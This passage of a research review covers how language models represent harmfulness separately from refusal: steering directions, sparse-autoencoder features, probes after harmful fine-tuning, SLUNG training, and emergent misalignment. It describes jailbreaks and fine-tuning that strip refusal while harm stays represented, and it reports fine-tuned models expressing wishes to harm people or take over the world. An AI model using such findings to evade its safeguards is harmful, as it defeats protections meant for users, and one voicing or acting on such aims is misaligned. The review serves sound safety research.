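The vectors grouped by harmfulness at the first position and by the model's behavior at the second. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones.

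Steering harmless requests along either direction made models refuse, so refusals alone could not show that the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request. It asked whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Their slides give these typical answers:

| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
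|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | "No" (direction reversed) | "No" |

Zhao and colleagues take the first row as evidence that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgment of harm. This evidence is weak by itself, because "No" is both the correct answer there and a typical refusal word. The second row is more informative, because adding the refusal direction made the model answer that a harmful request could not cause harm. It is hard to see why more refusal would make a request look harmless, so the direction probably just made "No" more likely.

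One reader objected that a true refusal would mean declining to answer the question, which is different from answering "No". Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may indeed work in a shallower way, by eliciting refusal tokens directly. They left open whether models represent declining as a general concept. If the direction is mostly a signal for refusal words, penalizing those words would probably weaken it, but there is no obvious reason this would change the harmfulness direction.

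Consistent with this, the same paper found that some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed strong, and that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests barely changed the harmfulness signal. A detector built on that signal caught 75% of the harmful requests that had got past Qwen2 through persuasive wording, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier. *HARC* (2026), however, found that jailbreaks suppress both signals before the model starts its answer. Its remedy is to train the two signals to move together.

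### From harm features to refusal features

Even if harmfulness and refusal are separate, one may cause the other. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested this in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden vector as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary and so allow finer distinctions than a single direction.

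Yeo and colleagues searched for features that influenced refusal in seven categories of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama turned up in every category, and they called these refusal features. They called features that turned up in only some categories harm features. They then suppressed the harm features and measured the activity of the refusal features and the probability of the token "I", with which many refusals begin. As a control, they suppressed a random set of features 100 times as large.

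| Model | Drop in refusal features | Same, random control | Drop in probability of "I" | Same, random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 48% | 5% | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 19% | 0.37 | 0.04 |

Harm features help drive refusal features, but about half of the refusal activity remained without them. The labels are somewhat loose, because a feature counted as "harm" based on where it affected refusal, not what it meant.

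Yeo and colleagues used the same features to study jailbreaks. They took harmful requests whose disguised wording had led a model to comply, had GPT-4o rewrite them plainly, and kept those that the model refused in plain form. In Llama, the refusal features were 40% weaker for the disguised version than for the plain one, but the harm features were only 10% weaker, so the model still represented most of what made the request harmful. In Gemma, the refusal features were 73% weaker and the harm features were 49% weaker, with the drop in harm features mainly at the template tokens just before the answer.

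Another of their experiments shows how a probe can mislead. They trained a probe on Llama's full hidden vectors, using only plain requests. It labeled as harmful 97% of the disguised requests that Llama had answered. This is weak evidence that Llama still represented the harm, because a random baseline labeled 99% of them harmful, and both gave nearly everything in the test the same label. A probe that used only the refusal features followed the model's behavior much more closely, labeling 83% of plain harmful requests as harmful and 34% of the disguised ones.

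### What refusal depends on

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied how much of its moral knowledge a model uses when it refuses. Most of the evidence comes from OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training. Three directions that separate moral from neutral text had almost reached their final form by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning rotated them by about 40 degrees, and later training left them there. But the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest precursor in the base model, so most of it must have formed after pretraining.

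Removing the refusal direction cut OLMo's refusal rate on the test requests from 25% to zero but changed its score on moral judgments by only 0.02. This is modest evidence because the starting rate was low, but a second experiment supports it. Reblitz-Richardson took 42 pairs of matched requests and copied part of the hidden vector from one request to the other. As the copied part grew from a single harm direction to all the moral directions, the model's moral judgments followed the copied material more closely. Copying the additional moral directions had almost no further effect on refusal, and about three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral directions.

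Not all other models behaved this way. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal drew on broad moral content, and the result for Qwen2.5-7B was unclear. In GPT-OSS-20B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, refusal depended on harm, but the reasoning could change whether the model refused. Findings about the refusal direction in one model family may therefore not apply to another.

### Probes after harmful fine-tuning

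A recent experiment suggests that the difference between harmful and harmless requests can remain detectable inside a model after training has removed nearly all refusal. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three code-writing models on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers. The models then complied with 97% to 98% of harmful requests on a cybersecurity test. The researchers also fitted probes to tell 300 harmful requests from 300 harmless ones, and measured AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing). In the later layers, AUC stayed above 0.97 for all three models, almost the same as before fine-tuning.

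This shows that the information was still there. Tian and colleagues point out that it doesn't show the original safety mechanism was unchanged, because they fitted a new probe to each model. A probe can also succeed on a model that never learned to refuse. Reblitz-Richardson's probe for moral content was 100% accurate at every OLMo checkpoint, including those from before any safety training. A high AUC after fine-tuning may therefore mean only that the model still represents the content of the text.

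Tian and colleagues also found refusal wording that persisted after the tendency to refuse was gone. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on a different harmful dataset, gave it 110 harmful requests and grouped the requests by the probability that the answer would open with a refusal.

| Probability of a refusal opening | Requests | Refusal opening followed by harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.6 | 10 | 9 |
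| 0.6–0.9 | 68 | 52 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 32 | 22 |

Even when the model was almost certain to open with a refusal, it went on to give harmful content about two-thirds of the time. Measuring the probability of refusal phrases would have suggested the model was still fairly safe.

### Producing harmful text and understanding it

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) weakens a model's ability to produce harmful answers, whereas the studies described so far weaken refusal and examine what is left. The researchers estimated how much each weight contributed to harmful answers, and set to zero the weights that mattered for those answers but not for ordinary tasks. These were 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

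The altered models gave far fewer harmful answers under jailbreaks. They could still detect harmful requests and explain their risks, but they often refused to do so until the researchers supplied the start of an answer. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, so most of the underlying knowledge must have survived. Conversely, impairing refusal left the ability to produce harmful answers intact. Refusal and this ability were not completely separate, however, because the altered models became more cautious in general and refused more harmless questions about financial advice.

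Orgad and colleagues' results on OLMo-3 checkpoints suggest that DPO, a form of preference training, reorganized how the model produces harmful text and didn't just change its wording. After pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, removing the weights helped mainly by making the model refuse, and the benefit largely disappeared once the researchers disabled refusal. From the DPO stage onward, much of the benefit remained even with refusal disabled. The penalty in DPO may not be responsible for this change, because DPO also rewards a preferred answer and no control run gave the model the same amount of other training. Orgad and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues, in which DPO bypassed a model's capacity for toxic text without erasing it.

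### SLUNG: reading risky text without writing it

An experiment with toxic text tests more directly whether an output penalty leaves knowledge in place. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) introduced SLUNG, a method that treats ordinary and risky tokens in the training text differently. Ordinary tokens get the usual likelihood loss, while risky tokens get either no loss (masking) or the unlikelihood loss.

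In both versions, the model still receives the risky tokens as context. If a forum post contains an insult and then a complaint about it, training never rewards the model for predicting the insult but does reward it for predicting the complaint, which is easier if the model's hidden vectors capture what the insult meant.

Wang and colleagues applied this to the last 4 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 1B. They replaced about 5% of those tokens with Reddit posts that contained toxic sentences. To measure understanding, they fitted probes that separated toxic from harmless comments. To measure production, they had the models continue 2,000 prompts and scored the results for toxicity. Both versions of SLUNG led to better probes and less toxic output than ordinary training on the same posts, and the advantage persisted after instruction tuning. Training on only the harmless Reddit sentences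 did not improve understanding, so the gain came from including the toxic ones.

Masking had fewer side effects than unlikelihood. On harmless Reddit text, perplexity was 17.14 with masking and 17.91 with unlikelihood, compared with 17.19 for the model trained only on the harmless sentences. The penalty had apparently made the model worse at predicting Reddit text in general. Masking also handled larger amounts of toxic text better. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because masking covered all possibly toxic sentences, whereas unlikelihood penalized only the clearly toxic ones and trained on the doubtful ones as usual. Penalizing the doubtful ones as well had slightly harmed the model.

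A second experiment used TOFU, a set of invented authors that also appears in unlearning research. The risky tokens were the authors' names. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 1B on statements about the authors, then asked it questions about them.

| Training | Answers containing a name | Fully correct | Partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary loss on everything | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
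| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood on names | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The untrained model often used names because it copied them from the question. After either kind of SLUNG training, the model mostly wrote "he" or "she" and still gave the facts. It lost about a quarter of the fully correct answers with masking and a fifth with the unlikelihood penalty. That difference is within the variation between runs, so there is no sign that the penalty caused a greater loss of knowledge than masking. Masking alone produced most of the effect on names, reducing their use from 34.3% to 4.1%.

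These models learned the facts while learning to avoid the names. A penalty on something a model already knows could work differently. Unlike a name, a refusal phrase also usually begins a course of action, and a model can't replace it with a pronoun. SLUNG makes it plausible that a model penalized for saying "I can't help with that" would still represent requests as harmful, but its results don't show what the model would then do with them.

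### Refusal and wider values

Losing refusal might also affect how a model answers questions unrelated to harmful requests. The best-known evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in unrelated settings. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. When asked unrelated questions, it sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned another copy, which they called the jailbroken model, to accept harmful requests.

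Betley and colleagues considered the insecure-code model different from the jailbroken one because it gave misaligned answers more often. The size of the difference seems to depend on the questions. According to Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked for their interesting results, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. A reader's comment under *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a later replication, puts the rates on the 48 questions at 5.7% for the insecure-code model and 5.2% for the jailbroken one. If these second-hand figures are correct, the two models were practically indistinguishable on the fairer set of questions. That could mean that learning to accept harmful requests spreads to other answers, or that neither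 kind of training had much effect on those questions. We would need the rate for unmodified GPT-4o on the same questions to tell which.

Later replications give conflicting results on how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, where misalignment on their own 240 prompts rose by 13.4 percentage points. Only two of 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. However, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* found it in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. Its three new training datasets produced small models that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent ones 99% of the time, compared with 6% and 69% in earlier work. Insecure code may be a weak trigger of misalignment in small models.

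A low rate of misaligned answers to ordinary questions can also be misleading. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined models trained on insecure code with an instruction to act as an evil assistant, a technique meant to stop the bad behavior from spreading. The models did better on standard tests, but the misalignment returned when the system prompt resembled the training context.

Researchers also disagree about what emergent misalignment is. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues that fine-tuning breaks the controls added after pretraining, and that the strange answers are what the underlying text predictor produces without them. The same damage would then cause both the loss of refusal and the misalignment. The evidence is mixed. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, models that started out better aligned got worse by a larger amount,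 as this account predicts. But two base models, which had little or no safety training to lose, also showed the effect in one of two runs. Orgad and colleagues found that removing the weights behind harmful answers did not reduce emergent misalignment, so harmful answers and emergent misalignment seem to depend at least partly on different weights.

All of these models learned by imitating examples. The jailbroken model imitated compliant answers, which can teach a model to be generally willing to cause harm as well as not to refuse. A penalty on refusal phrases provides no such examples, so its effect on the model's wider values could be smaller, or just less predictable.

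### The missing experiment

None of the studies discussed here trained a model with a penalty on refusal phrases alone and then examined its internal representations. Yoon, Jeung and colleagues used DPO to penalize refusals, but they also rewarded helpful answers and did not probe for harmfulness. SLUNG used both a token penalty and probes, but it penalized toxic text rather than refusals. Tian and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues examined the internal representations of models that no longer refused, but they had trained those models by imitation.

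An experiment to fill the gap would start with identical copies of one safety-trained research model and train each copy differently:

| Training | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|
| Unlikelihood loss on refusal phrases only | The effect of the penalty itself |
| The same loss on random tokens from the same answers | Whether the choice of tokens matters |
| Refusals with the stock phrases masked | Whether removing the reward is enough |
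| Imitation of compliant answers | How the penalty differs from the usual method |
| Ordinary instructions, for as many updates | How much any fine-tuning changes the model |

The second row is the control that Welleck and colleagues used for repetition. Each kind of training would need several runs, because emergent misalignment often appeared in one run and not in another. It would also help to compare the penalized and imitation-trained copies when their use of refusal phrases had fallen equally far. Otherwise, a difference between them might only mean that one was trained harder.

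The measurements would have to separate three possible outcomes:

| Measurement | Only the wording changed | Refusal weakened, harmfulness still represented | Harmfulness representation damaged too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal phrases | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer |
| Answers that contain the harmful content requested | No change | More | More |
| Return to refusing after a forced compliant opening | No change | Less often | Less often |
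| Correct answers on whether a request could cause harm | No change | No change | Fewer |
| Refusals when researchers add the harmfulness direction | No change | Fewer | Fewer |

A model's wider values could shift in any of the three cases, so checking for this would require a separate test with unrelated questions, like those used to study emergent misalignment.

Probes would need care because a probe fitted to the original model and reused unchanged tests whether the old representation is still in place, while a newly fitted one tests only whether the information exists somewhere in the model. If the old probe failed and the new one worked, the representation might simply have rotated, as OLMo's moral directions did during ordinary fine-tuning. Steering along each direction could then show which of them, if either, still led to a refusal.
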